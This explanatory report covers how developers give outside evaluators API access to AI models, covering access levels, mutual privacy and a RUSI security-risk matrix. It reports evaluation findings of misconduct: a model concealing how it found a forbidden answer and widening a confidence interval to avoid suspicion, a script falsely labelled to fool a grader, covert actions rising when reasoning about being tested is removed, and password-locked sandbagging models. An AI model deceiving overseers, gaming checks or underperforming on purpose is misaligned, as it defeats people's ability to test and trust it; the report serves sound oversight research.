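# APIs for giving outside evaluators controlled and secure access to AI systems

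## What is evaluator access, and why does it run through an interface?

Evaluator access is the permission and technical means for people outside an AI company to test its models. The company, called the developer, trains a model and holds its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so developers usually don't give outside evaluators a copy. Instead, evaluators send requests to a model running on the developer's computers through an application programming interface (API), which defines the requests a program can send to a system and the answers it gets back.

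The design of the interface determines which tests an evaluator can run. An API that returns only text supports fewer tests than one that also returns some of the model's internal numbers, but it reveals less about the model.

### Who the evaluators are and what they test

CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes the field as a handful of small groups, most of them nonprofits. METR measures, among other things, how well models carry out substantial general-purpose tasks. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. Governments also test models. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study from the British defence think tank RUSI.

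Hurel and colleagues list four common kinds of test:

- Dangerous-capability tests ask whether a model could enable large-scale harm, for example by helping someone to build a biological weapon or by automating cyberattacks.
- Propensity tests look for misaligned tendencies such as deception or sabotage.
- Safeguard tests check whether a model's protections hold when someone tries to get around them. A prompt that succeeds is a jailbreak.
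- Human uplift tests assess how far a model would help a malicious person with a harmful task in real life.

One evaluation often combines several of these. In November 2024 the US and UK institutes published their first joint pre-release test, of an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reported that the model completed 90% of the cyber tasks set at non-expert level and 36% of those at apprentice level. Under jailbreaks it also gave "answers that should have been prevented". Current models are far more capable, but outside testing has continued. In July 2026 Anthropic again reported cyber tests by the UK institute, this time of Claude Opus 5.

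Evaluators often ran such tests on the final version of a model, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). In autumn 2026, some developers let evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI had signed agreements with four evaluators.

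### The path of a query through a model

When an evaluator sends a multiple-choice question to a commercial service, the question may first pass through a safety classifier, a separate program that blocks requests it scores as dangerous. The service may also add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the question.

The software then splits the text into tokens, the units that a language model processes. A short word is usually one token, but a longer one may become several. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) gives the example of "computation", which might be split into "com", "put" and "ation". The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Within each layer, a mechanism called attention carries information between positions in the text, and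 a block of artificial neurons transforms the result. The intermediate numbers are called activations. They vary with the text, while the weights used to compute them stay the same from query to query.

After the last layer the model produces a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

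Here z(i) is the logit of token i, the sum runs over all tokens j, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls randomness. If A, B and C have logits of 2, 1 and 0, and every other token's logit is too low to matter, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9% at a temperature of 1, and about 87%, 12% and 2% at 0.5. As the temperature falls towards zero, A's probability approaches 100%.

The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the computation again for the next token. Many models use this loop to write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, and then the answer. A final filter may check the output before it leaves the developer's servers.

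An evaluator who receives only text sees the letter A and has to repeat the question many times to estimate that A had a 67% chance. If the API also returns log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities, a single reply is enough to work out the figure. An interface could give access at any of the points in this table.

| Point on the path | What an API could return | What change it could accept |
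|---|---|---|
| Input | The safety classifier's verdict | A different system prompt; the classifier switched off |
| Embeddings | The list of numbers for each token | Altered numbers |
| Layers | Activations and attention patterns | Activations set to zero, or swapped for those from another text |
| Logits | Logits or log-probabilities, for some tokens or all | Another temperature or another rule for choosing tokens |
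| Output | The answer, with or without the chain of thought | The output filter switched off |
| Weights | The weights themselves, or gradients | Fine-tuning, or direct edits |

Gradients are numbers that measure how a small change in each weight would alter the model's error on a task. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new examples, using gradients to change the weights.

Permission to read a model's internals is separate from permission to change them. Bucknall and Trager point out that a researcher can set part of a model to zero and watch how its behaviour changes without learning the original values. A researcher can also train a probe, a small classifier that detects some property of the text from the model's activations, without seeing the activations. An API can therefore support some analysis of a model's internals while returning very little of them.

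### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

The usual terms for levels of access come from software testing, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines them for AI. With black-box access, an evaluator designs inputs and studies the outputs. Grey-box access adds limited access to the system's internals, such as token probabilities or some activations. White-box access is full access to the system, including weights, activations and gradients.

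Black-box access can go beyond ordinary use of a model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) includes in it the full chain of thought, the option to switch off safety classifiers, and the use of a helpful-only model, one not trained to refuse harmful requests. All of these change what the evaluator can learn, but the evaluator still sees only text.

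The sources disagree about whether fine-tuning is white-box or grey-box access. Casper and colleagues count it as white-box. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box, and call it white-box only when the evaluator also defines the error that training reduces. Grey-box fits the ordinary case better, because the evaluator uploads examples and uses the altered model without seeing its weights.

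Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, or remote white-box access, in which the evaluator can run any white-box analysis through an interface but cannot copy the weights. They treat access to documents, training data and source code as a separate category, since an evaluator can have extensive access to the model and little to these materials, or the reverse.

### What each side has to protect

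A developer has three things to guard. The most valuable are the model's weights, since training a leading model costs tens of millions of dollars or more. Next are its methods, which include the network design, training recipe and training data. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, cite an estimate that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months, so a leaked method saves a competitor a lot of money. The third is hazardous capability. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers with chemical or biological weapons. Evaluators may need access to that unprotected version to test what the model can do.

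Evaluators need to keep their test questions and methods secret. If the questions reach a future model's training data, a high score may reflect memory rather than ability. Questions about weapons or cyberattacks can also be dangerous in themselves. If a developer learns the methods, it could make its system behave differently during the test. Bucknall and colleagues compare this problem with the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in the cars recognised the official emissions test from signs such as steering wheel position and ran the emission controls differently outside it. An AI developer would hardly need such detection software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout.

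Bucknall and colleagues describe the conflict in set notation. P(M) is the information that the developer wants to keep private, and R(M) is the information that it requires. P(E) and R(E) are the equivalents for the evaluator. A mutual privacy problem exists when P(M) ∩ R(E) and P(E) ∩ R(M) are both non-empty. Activations fall in the first overlap because they can help an attacker reconstruct a model, and evaluators need them to study its internal workings. The second overlap arises because the developer wants assurance that the evaluator is keeping to the agreed limits. The simplest way to get it is to monitor what the evaluator sends, including private test questions that the developer has no other need to read.

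The two simplest arrangements each protect only one party. If the developer hands over the weights, the evaluator can test in private, but the model is only as safe as the evaluator's computers, and the developer cannot take it back. If the evaluator sends prompts to the developer's servers, the weights stay with the developer, but the developer can record every prompt. According to Bucknall and colleagues, these evaluators have little beyond the developer's word that it keeps no logs. The makers of the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI responded by testing OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of puzzles and withholding their fully private set. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a processor, are one proposed solution.

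Some people doubt that evaluators should keep their methods secret. After an audit by the group that became METR, Anthropic staff wrote in 2023 that they could have helped it find more concerning behaviour if they had known more about its approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could provide much of this help by giving evaluators deeper access and more information, and that independence is worth some duplicated work. The reply is reasonable, but it would require developers to reveal more of their own secrets so that evaluators can keep theirs. Such disclosure is already hard to negotiate. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, one sticking point between evaluators and developers is that what a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be evidence about a model's risks.

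### Structured access

The idea of using an interface to manage this conflict grew out of a debate among AI researchers around 2020 about which models and code to release. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argued that this question was too narrow. A model is a file that people can inspect, copy and pass on, but it is also a tool, and a developer can let people use the tool in limited ways without giving them the file. Shevlane called this "structured access" and gave OpenAI's API for its GPT-3 models as an early example.

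The argument rests on Shevlane's conclusion that no amount of disclosed information limits people to beneficial uses. For example, Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT produced offensive text, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Anyone who found a substitute for that code could use the model in full, while everyone else could not use it at all. Disclosure is also permanent, whereas the operator of an interface can change its rules or close an account.

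Structured access needs controls on who may use the model and for what. It also needs controls on modification and reproduction, which stop users from removing those limits or rebuilding the model without them. Shevlane suggested that outside researchers could send an analysis program to the developer, which would run it on the model and return the results.

One objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in the developer's hands. Shevlane answered that governments or independent bodies could set the rules and could require developers to give outside researchers a minimum level of access. The objection is stronger for evaluators than for ordinary customers, because the company being evaluated controls the evaluators' access.

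Bucknall and Trager applied the idea to safety research and evaluation. Under their principle of "minimally sufficient access", each researcher gets the least access that the task requires, much like the long-standing rule of least privilege in computer security. Minimally sufficient access is easy to apply to a fixed set of questions that needs only text replies, but much harder to apply to exploratory work. One researcher told them that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, would "need everything" for the time being.

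### How an evaluation API differs from a commercial one

Anyone with an account can test a released model through the developer's commercial API. That API is meant for building products, and several of its ordinary features spoil tests.

Safety filters are the clearest example. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review, explains that the two are the same underlying model, except that Fable has classifiers on top. With the earlier Fable 5, requests that the classifiers flagged as restricted went to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to a forum reader's summary of Anthropic's *System Card*. An evaluator who asked Fable 5 dangerous biology questions could therefore have ended up measuring Opus. Evaluators need the filters off to test capabilities and on to test safeguards, and comparing the two results shows how much the filters achieve.

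An evaluator needs roughly 9,500 independent trials to estimate a failure rate of about 1% to within 0.2 percentage points with 95% confidence. Charnock and colleagues warn that rate limits, which cap how many requests a customer may send in a given time, may keep evaluators from reaching statistically significant results. Price can have the same effect on academic groups.

Terms of use are a legal obstacle to testing safeguards, because evaluators have to try to make the model produce material that the terms forbid. Evaluators therefore need a safe harbour, which is an agreement that the developer will not penalise them for breaking the usual terms within a defined scope.

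Commercial models may also change without notice, and customers often know little about what they are using. Bucknall and Trager describe a researcher who attributed a model's odd behaviour to reinforcement learning from human feedback, then learned after publication that the developer had not used that method on the model.

Bucknall and Trager recommended separate "research APIs" to fix these problems. Such an API would identify the exact model and keep old versions available so that others could repeat a test. It would also return logits, allow fine-tuning and offer families of related models for comparison. A developer could build it on the same systems as its commercial API, or run it separately if the extra security would slow the service for paying customers. Bucknall and colleagues found that by 2025 some evaluators had looser rate limits, subsidised use or custom fine-tuning, but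 otherwise had much the same access as any other user.

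## What does each kind of test need, and what does limited access miss?

Testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon requires different access from testing whether it deceives its users. Evaluators also need more than an interface. Charnock and colleagues divide access into model access, model information and time. Model access is the set of functions that the interface offers. Model information covers the training data, the deployment settings, and the developer's own test results and safety measures. Time matters because an evaluator can do little in a few days, even with an interface that offers many functions.

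### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues combine the three aspects into access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level includes what the one before it offers.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Text replies before release, chain of thought, helpful-only versions, checkpoints, safety classifiers that can be switched off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, choice of sampling method, log-probabilities, classifier responses | Full activations, gradients and logits; fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines; direct access to the classifiers |
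| Information | System prompt, available tools, topics included in and excluded from training, assertions about internal tests, description of safety measures | Non-public tool and sampling settings, detailed account of internal test methods | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | The same | More than 20 business days |
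| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, where the release decision depends on the result |

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model from some point in its training.

The levels follow the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, under which developers should give evaluators "appropriate" access. The code doesn't define what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to the code's "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" methods. They worked from public reports of the access companies had already given, so the levels partly reflect past practice. For example, AL2 includes no more access to training data than AL1, because no leading developer appeared to have disclosed more. An evaluator therefore can't tell from the level alone whether the access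 will be enough to answer a given question. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues judged AL2 "clearly within reach" for leading developers. They knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model.

The three aspects affect one another. Detailed documents are of little use to an evaluator who has no time to read them, and log-probabilities can partly make up for a short test period. But one aspect can't fully replace another. For example, a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour) is very hard to find from text replies, even with the whole training dataset.

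### How the case for deeper access developed

In 2023, many evaluators could do their work using only text. Bucknall and Trager interviewed 12 researchers and classified 66 AI safety papers, which either came from five AI companies and research groups or cited their work. They sorted access into five kinds: sampling from a model, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying them, and having related models and background information. Five of the 15 evaluation papers relied entirely on an API, but none of the 19 alignment papers or 25 interpretability papers did.

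The interviewees said sampling was enough for much evaluation work, although they expected this to change as models improved. One referred to the "low-hanging fruit" still available. The survey probably understates what evaluators needed even then, because it counted what researchers did with the access they had. Seven interviewees, all based mainly at universities, said what access they could get largely determined which projects they took on.

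Casper and colleagues made the first full case for deeper access in 2024. A black-box test can show that a failure exists by finding an input that triggers it, but without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can show that no failures remain. Testing every input is infeasible because there are far more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe.

Casper and colleagues argued that gradients would help evaluators search for inputs that cause failures, and that fine-tuning would bring out abilities that safety training had only suppressed. They also hoped that interpretability would provide evidence that a model did not have a particular failure, such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter a user's opinions. In their example, if no classifier could predict from a model's internals whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, the model would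 be unlikely to adjust its answers to the user's politics.

When Casper and colleagues wrote their paper, all publicly known outside audits of leading models had been black-box. Some of their best evidence on attacks came from image models. Researchers have since tested several of their claims on language models, and the claim about fine-tuning has held up best.

### Capability ceilings and hidden abilities

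A dangerous-capability test is meant to find the most that a model can do. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, but it may also mean that the model refused, a filter blocked the exchange, the evaluator chose poor prompts, or the model held back. AL1 includes helpful-only versions and disabled classifiers, which rule out most of the refusals and blocking. It also includes the chain of thought, which helps show whether the model tried and failed or chose to give a weak answer.

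Evaluators also need information about the system prompt and the developer's own tests. An instruction in the system prompt can cause a refusal that looks like inability. Charnock and colleagues point to cases in which developers reported results only with the safeguards on, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be after a successful jailbreak. An evaluator with the full internal reports could notice this.

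Even a helpful-only model may have abilities that prompts fail to bring out. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied 65 versions of a small open model after training meant to remove hazardous knowledge. They tried to recover the knowledge through prompts and by changing the model's weights or activations. Fine-tuning did at least as well as the best of five prompt-based methods on 64 of the 65 versions. On 60, it also matched or beat another method, which the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret from most of the team.

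These results matter even for a model the public will use only through prompts. Evaluators can't try jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet, but a fine-tuned score gives them a cautious estimate of what a better jailbreak might achieve. The comparison was also demanding, because two of the five prompt-based methods used gradients, which an ordinary API doesn't provide. The results support what Casper and colleagues said about fine-tuning. However, all the models were derived from a single 8-billion-parameter model, so the margin may differ for much larger models.

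### Rare behaviour

Suppose that a model answers a certain prompt with a certain harmful reply once in 10,000 times. If a deployed service received that prompt a million times, it would give the reply about 100 times. An evaluator who collects n independent replies will see it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the probability of the reply. For a 95% chance, (1 − p)ⁿ has to fall to 0.05, which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). With p = 0.0001, n is 29,956, or about 30,000 replies. For any small p the answer is close to 3/p. That number is only enough to see the reply once. To estimate its frequency with a standard error of a tenth of the true value, the evaluator would need about a million replies, and every new prompt would need its own run.

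Log-probabilities can replace all that sampling if the evaluator knows the exact text to look for. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it, so the logarithms add up:

log P(string) = Σ log P(token k | prompt, tokens 1 to k − 1)

If a reply has five tokens with probabilities of 10%, 20%, 25%, 50% and 4%, the probability of the whole reply is their product, 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. The model can compute all five in one pass over the text, but the API must let the evaluator supply the text to be scored. Some interfaces return log-probabilities only for the few most likely tokens at each position, which may leave out a token with a 4% chance.

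This method still misses paraphrases. An evaluator usually cares about a kind of behaviour, such as giving dangerous advice, which the model can express in many ways. The probability of the behaviour is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that count as examples of it. Suppose there are 1,000 such strings, each with a probability of one in a million. An evaluator who scored only one of them could conclude that the behaviour almost never happens. In fact it would appear in one reply out of 1,000, and about 3,000 samples would probably reveal it. The evaluator can score a list of paraphrases and add the results, but the total is only a lower bound because the list is never complete.

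Models that reason before they answer add a further complication. The log-probability of an answer depends on the chain of thought that came before it, and the model might have written a different one. The overall probability is

P(answer) = Σ P(reasoning) × P(answer | reasoning)

summed over every possible chain of thought. In practice an evaluator can sample a few hundred chains and average the answer's probability after each. This usually gives a more precise estimate than counting answers, because each chain yields a probability instead of a yes or no. It helps much less when the rare event is the reasoning itself, for instance a plan to deceive that appears in one chain out of 10,000.

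Log-probabilities are therefore most useful for multiple-choice tests and fixed phrases, and evaluators still need to sample outputs to test open-ended behaviour. Developers have a reason to restrict access to log-probabilities, because they can help an outsider work out a model's size and design.

### Deception and the chain of thought

A deceptive answer can look like an honest one. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report published with the model, gives an example. The model had been told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing another problem, it ran too broad a search and accidentally saw the answer. It submitted the figure without saying how it had found it, and widened the confidence interval to avoid suspicion. In its reasoning, it wrote that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight". Someone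 who saw only the submission would have seen a correct number with a believable margin of error.

An evaluator needs the raw chain of thought to catch this kind of behaviour, meaning the text the model wrote rather than a summary. Raw reasoning can also reveal evaluation awareness, as when a model writes that it is probably being tested. Reading such a remark doesn't show whether the suspicion changed what the model did. To find out, someone has to edit the reasoning and let the model continue from there.

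OpenAI and Apollo Research did this with OpenAI's o3. They measured how often the model took covert actions, in which it hides misconduct from the people it works for. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the AI auditing institute AVERI, reports that the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the experimenters removed reasoning about being tested. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

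The two comparisons start from different rates, so they are best read separately. Both show an effect in the same direction, and because the experimenters changed the reasoning themselves, the results are evidence of causation, not just correlation. If o3 behaves in deployment much as it does without the test-related reasoning, an evaluator who treated 13.2% as the deployment rate would have missed almost half of the covert actions. The true gap could be larger, because a model may still suspect a test after someone deletes the sentence expressing that suspicion. However, the experiment covers only one model, and an edited chain of thought may be unlike anything the model would have written itself.

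Apollo Research uses the experiment to argue for white-box access, but this test needs less. The API only has to accept an edited chain of thought and let the model continue from it, without returning activations or weights. None of the three access levels lists this function. A developer could add it to AL1 or AL2, but would have to consider that users can also edit a model's reasoning to get around its refusals.

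### What the model does not write

Sometimes the chain of thought contains nothing suspicious. In one training task, Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, which are small programs that automate steps. It used them anyway and put a variable named "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. Its written reasoning never mentioned a grader, but when Anthropic translated the model's activations into words, the descriptions referred to misleading an automatic checker. Anthropic didn't test whether this hidden reasoning caused the behaviour.

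The translation tool is called an activation verbalizer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how it works. They start from two copies of the model under study. One copy learns to turn an activation into a short text, and the other, cut off partway through its layers, learns to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for reducing the difference:

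error = ‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original activation and ĥ is the rebuilt one. If the second copy can rebuild the activation well, the text must carry much of the information in it. After training, the rebuilt activations accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals. The texts often contain invented details, so the researchers trust general themes more than specific claims, especially when a theme recurs at several tokens.

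Anthropic used the verbalizer to look for unspoken evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview during automated audits, in which one model tests another in invented scenarios. Anthropic first removed the transcripts in which the scenario itself mentioned testing or monitoring. It then applied the verbalizer just before each reply and graded whether the resulting text described a test. It found no awareness in 83.0% of the turns, unclear signs in 9.4% and awareness in 7.6%. Apollo Research puts unspoken awareness at 6.5% of turns and spoken awareness at 0.8%, and the remaining 0.3% showed both. An evaluator with only the transcripts would have missed most of the cases.

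As a control, Anthropic examined 465 transcripts of its own staff using the model for programming. Only seven of about 2,700 turns showed hidden awareness, and none showed spoken awareness. The difference suggests that the verbalizer detects something real about test scenarios. But ordinary programming is so unlike a tense ethical dilemma that the comparison may make the verbalizer look more reliable than it is, and Anthropic acknowledges that false alarms could be more common in high-stakes deployments. Anthropic also built a probe for evaluation awareness by a different method, but it was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer.

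Nobody can check these measurements against what the model "really" believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the readings changed when they should, using another model, Claude Opus 4.6. They compared evaluations with real use, rewrote test scenarios to be more realistic, and altered the model's internal signals of being tested. The readings moved in the expected direction each time, even in transcripts where the model said almost nothing about being tested. This makes it reasonable to believe that unspoken awareness exists and that the tool can detect it, though the exact figure of 6.5% deserves less confidence.

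It is less clear how much the awareness affected behaviour. Mythos Preview's alignment scores showed no obvious difference in the scenarios that produced the most unspoken awareness. Anthropic also tried to suppress the awareness directly, a technique called steering. The researchers recorded the model's activations on prompts in which an agent recognises a test, and on similar prompts in which it doesn't. Subtracting one average from the other gave a direction, v, associated with recognising a test. While the model ran, they pushed its activations the opposite way:

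h′ = h − αv

Here α sets the strength of the push. Anthropic chose roughly the largest value that didn't make the model's output strange, and used random directions as a control.

Steering made the model misbehave moderately more often, mostly by cooperating with users who wanted to misuse it. Deception rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it, and the effects on power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. For the loss-of-control behaviour that most concerns Apollo Research, these results are much weaker evidence than the o3 experiment. They still don't show that evaluation awareness is harmless, because steering may have removed only part of it and a later model may respond differently. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 also showed significant rates of evaluation awareness, which it didn't always put into words.

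An outside evaluator would need AL3 to repeat these studies, because they involve reading and changing activations. The verbalizer starts as a copy of the model, so a developer that wants to keep the model's weights private would have to run the verbalizer for the evaluator and return only the descriptions.

Interpretability has thus begun to do part of what Casper and colleagues hoped for. In a separate test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, and agents with the verbalizer found the root cause more often than those without it. These tools still cannot prove that a problem is absent, because a verbalizer may fail to mention deception that is present.

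### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging, in which a model conceals its abilities, is hard to detect with any kind of access, because the evaluator has to work out whether a low score is genuine. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic tested ten detection methods. A red team prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three that were harmless, and a blue team tried to tell them apart.

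The red team trained one sandbagger, called Cedar, to imitate a much smaller model unless a password appeared in the prompt. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking exercises. To provoke false alarms, the red team also gave some of the models odd habits, such as using too many double negatives. One harmless model was a small model with extra layers that did nothing, so it looked suspiciously weak for its size.

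The blue team had the weights of all five models. In the first phase, which lasted 160 person-hours, it could read transcripts, vary the prompts and run probes, but it couldn't train the models or use gradients. It classified only one of the five correctly. It accused all three harmless models and recommended deploying only Cedar, which was one of the two that weren't harmless.

Reading the transcripts failed because Cedar made the kind of mistakes a weaker model really makes. Prompting failed because new prompts often raised the scores of harmless models as much as those of the sandbaggers. The deception probes did better, giving clearly raised readings on Cedar across many tasks, but the blue team didn't trust them enough to act on the result. Its caution was reasonable, because the probes also reacted to the double negatives in a harmless model and didn't work properly on Oak. The team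 therefore had no reliable way to tell that the readings on Cedar were correct.

In the second phase, which took 80 person-hours, the blue team could also fine-tune the models. It trained them on a single correct solution to a test question and checked whether their scores jumped. Cedar's score jumped, and the team correctly changed its verdict. The team also dropped its suspicion of one harmless model but wrongly lowered its suspicion of Oak, so it finished with two correct verdicts out of five. It had run out of time to try the method on hacking exercises, where a later analysis found that a single example would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points.

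Fine-tuning worked better for recovering abilities than for detecting sandbagging. It recovered the full performance of both sandbagging models, but it also raised one harmless model's score on a science test by 10 points, so a higher score after fine-tuning doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. This matters less for a dangerous-capability test, because the evaluator can report the higher score without knowing why the first one was low.

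The ten methods' results follow a similar pattern. None of the three black-box methods was reliable. The four methods that used the model's internals gave promising but ambiguous results, and three of them were tried only after the game, when the answers were known. Of the three training methods, one worked well, one helped only against broad sandbagging, and one failed. The most successful method needs only the fine-tuning in AL2, while probes need the activations in AL3. For this problem, a developer could give evaluators much of the benefit of deeper access without exposing the most sensitive numbers.

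The game may make sandbagging look easier or harder to detect than it is. Its rules let the red team train models to fool black-box methods but not white-box detectors, which favoured the white-box detectors. Models with a password may also be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags for reasons of its own. But the red team trained the models directly to underperform, so there was no plan to find in the chain of thought, and a model that reasoned its way to sandbagging might be easier to catch. There was only one blue team, but it ran short of time even with full copies of the models, which supports Charnock and colleagues' decision to treat time as a separate aspect of access.

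### Stable versions and equal access

Every result described here comes from one version of one model. Anthropic ran its steering experiments on an early version of Mythos Preview with a slightly different set of scenarios, so the steering figures can't be combined directly with the awareness rates for the later version. Comparing versions is harder for outsiders, who may not know what changed. Bucknall and Trager cite researchers who gave up comparing two families of OpenAI models because they couldn't tell whether instruction training was the only difference.

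The stable versions that Bucknall and Trager recommended would make repeat tests possible and make it harder for a developer to publish only its best run. But developers are still changing the model before release, so the longer an evaluator spends on a frozen version, the more that version may differ from the one the public receives. Repeating a sample of the tests on the final version would show whether the earlier results still hold.

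Apollo Research proposes that outside evaluators get access functionally equivalent to what the developer's internal testers used, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it or that an alternative works as well. Under this rule, a developer that steers its model to suppress evaluation awareness would offer outsiders a "steerable endpoint", a version of the model with the same steering available. Evaluators could switch the steering on without necessarily seeing the vectors behind it. Apollo Research also wants a fixed minimum of access that includes raw chain of thought, activations, fine-tuning and versions of the model with fewer safeguards.

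Apollo Research is in the business of evaluating models and would benefit from the rule, but the argument for it is sound. A developer that considers ordinary tests too unreliable for its own decisions can hardly justify offering outsiders only those tests. The rule would also keep up with new methods, whereas a fixed list such as AL1 to AL3 needs regular revision. The rule's weakness is that outside evaluators' access depends on the developer's choices. If a company never examines its model's activations, equal access gives outsiders no right to do so. Outsiders also can't claim equal access unless the company tells them how it ran its internal tests.

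## Which security risks does evaluator access add?

Deeper access makes tests more informative, but it also creates more ways to steal or misuse a model. The most detailed public account of these risks comes from a taskforce at the think tank RUSI. Hurel and colleagues held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and wrote up the taskforce's work in May 2026. They drew on 39 experts, including evaluators, security specialists and people from leading AI developers. Google supported the project and, as a developer, has an interest in how much access evaluators get, but evaluators also took part, and the study argues against blanket restrictions. The taskforce considered only closed models, and only tests by evaluation companies and independent researchers, not by government regulators.

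### Seven categories of risk

Hurel and colleagues sort the dangers into seven categories:

- Model theft: someone obtains a working copy of the model, either by taking the weights or by distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of the old one.
- Capability reconstruction: someone learns enough about the training methods and data to build a similar model.
- Model manipulation: someone alters the model itself, for instance by planting a backdoor. The change lasts, and it affects everyone who later uses that version.
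- Jailbreak or safety bypass: someone gets around the model's protections without altering the model.
- Accidental exposure: a mistake reveals sensitive material, with no attacker involved.
- Credential compromise: an attacker gets hold of an evaluator's password, key or other login details.
- Access persistence: an account stays open after the evaluation has ended, and someone goes on using it.

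They treat weaponisation, the use of a model to cause real-world harm such as a cyberattack, as a possible outcome of the other seven.

An attacker with a stolen login may at first be able only to send prompts, then find a flaw that gives them wider rights over the system. This is known as privilege escalation, and it is one reason the taskforce did not regard shallow access as safe.

### The Access–Risk Matrix

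The taskforce's main product is a matrix that rates how much each type of access contributes to each of these risks. A high rating means the access is a primary mechanism for the attack, which would be much harder without it. Medium means the access makes the attack meaningfully easier but is not the main mechanism, and low means it contributes only slightly or indirectly. A dash marks combinations the taskforce considered not applicable.

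| Type of access | Theft | Recon-struction | Manipu-lation | Safety bypass | Weapon-isation | Accidental exposure | Credentials | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing internals | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
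| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and environment | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

The matrix rates queries as a medium theft risk because they make distillation possible. It rates access to a model's internals as high risk, since anyone who can read the weights can copy them exactly. But it gives weights, activations and details of the model's design a single rating, and an interface that returns only activations, or only a probe's result, should carry a smaller risk of theft. The matrix therefore doesn't show how dangerous remote white-box access would be.

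Write access, the ability to change a model's internals, gets a high rating for manipulation risk. Someone with this access could remove the model's safety training or plant a backdoor. How far the damage spreads depends on which copy of the model they can change. If the developer applies an evaluator's fine-tuning to a separate copy, the altered model never reaches the public, but someone could still steal that copy or use it to cause harm.

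Training data gets a high rating for reconstruction. Hurel and colleagues call the methods, data processes and alignment techniques behind a model its "blueprint".

Every type of access in the matrix carries some risk, including plain queries. Write access carries the most, with four high ratings. Stolen logins and forgotten accounts make the other risks worse because an intruder gets whatever rights the evaluator had. If an account is left open, an intruder can also collect answers for months when the evaluation was meant to last two weeks.

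### How much the ratings can bear

The ratings describe how much a kind of access contributes to an attack. They don't measure how likely the attack is, or how much evaluators add to the existing risk. Queries, for example, have a high rating for safety bypass, but any customer can try to jailbreak a released model, so an evaluator who sends prompts to the same model with the same filters adds almost no risk. The added risk comes from access that customers don't have, such as unreleased models, helpful-only versions and looser rate limits. The developer may also have asked the evaluator to find ways around the safeguards, in which case the risk lies in what happens to the findings.

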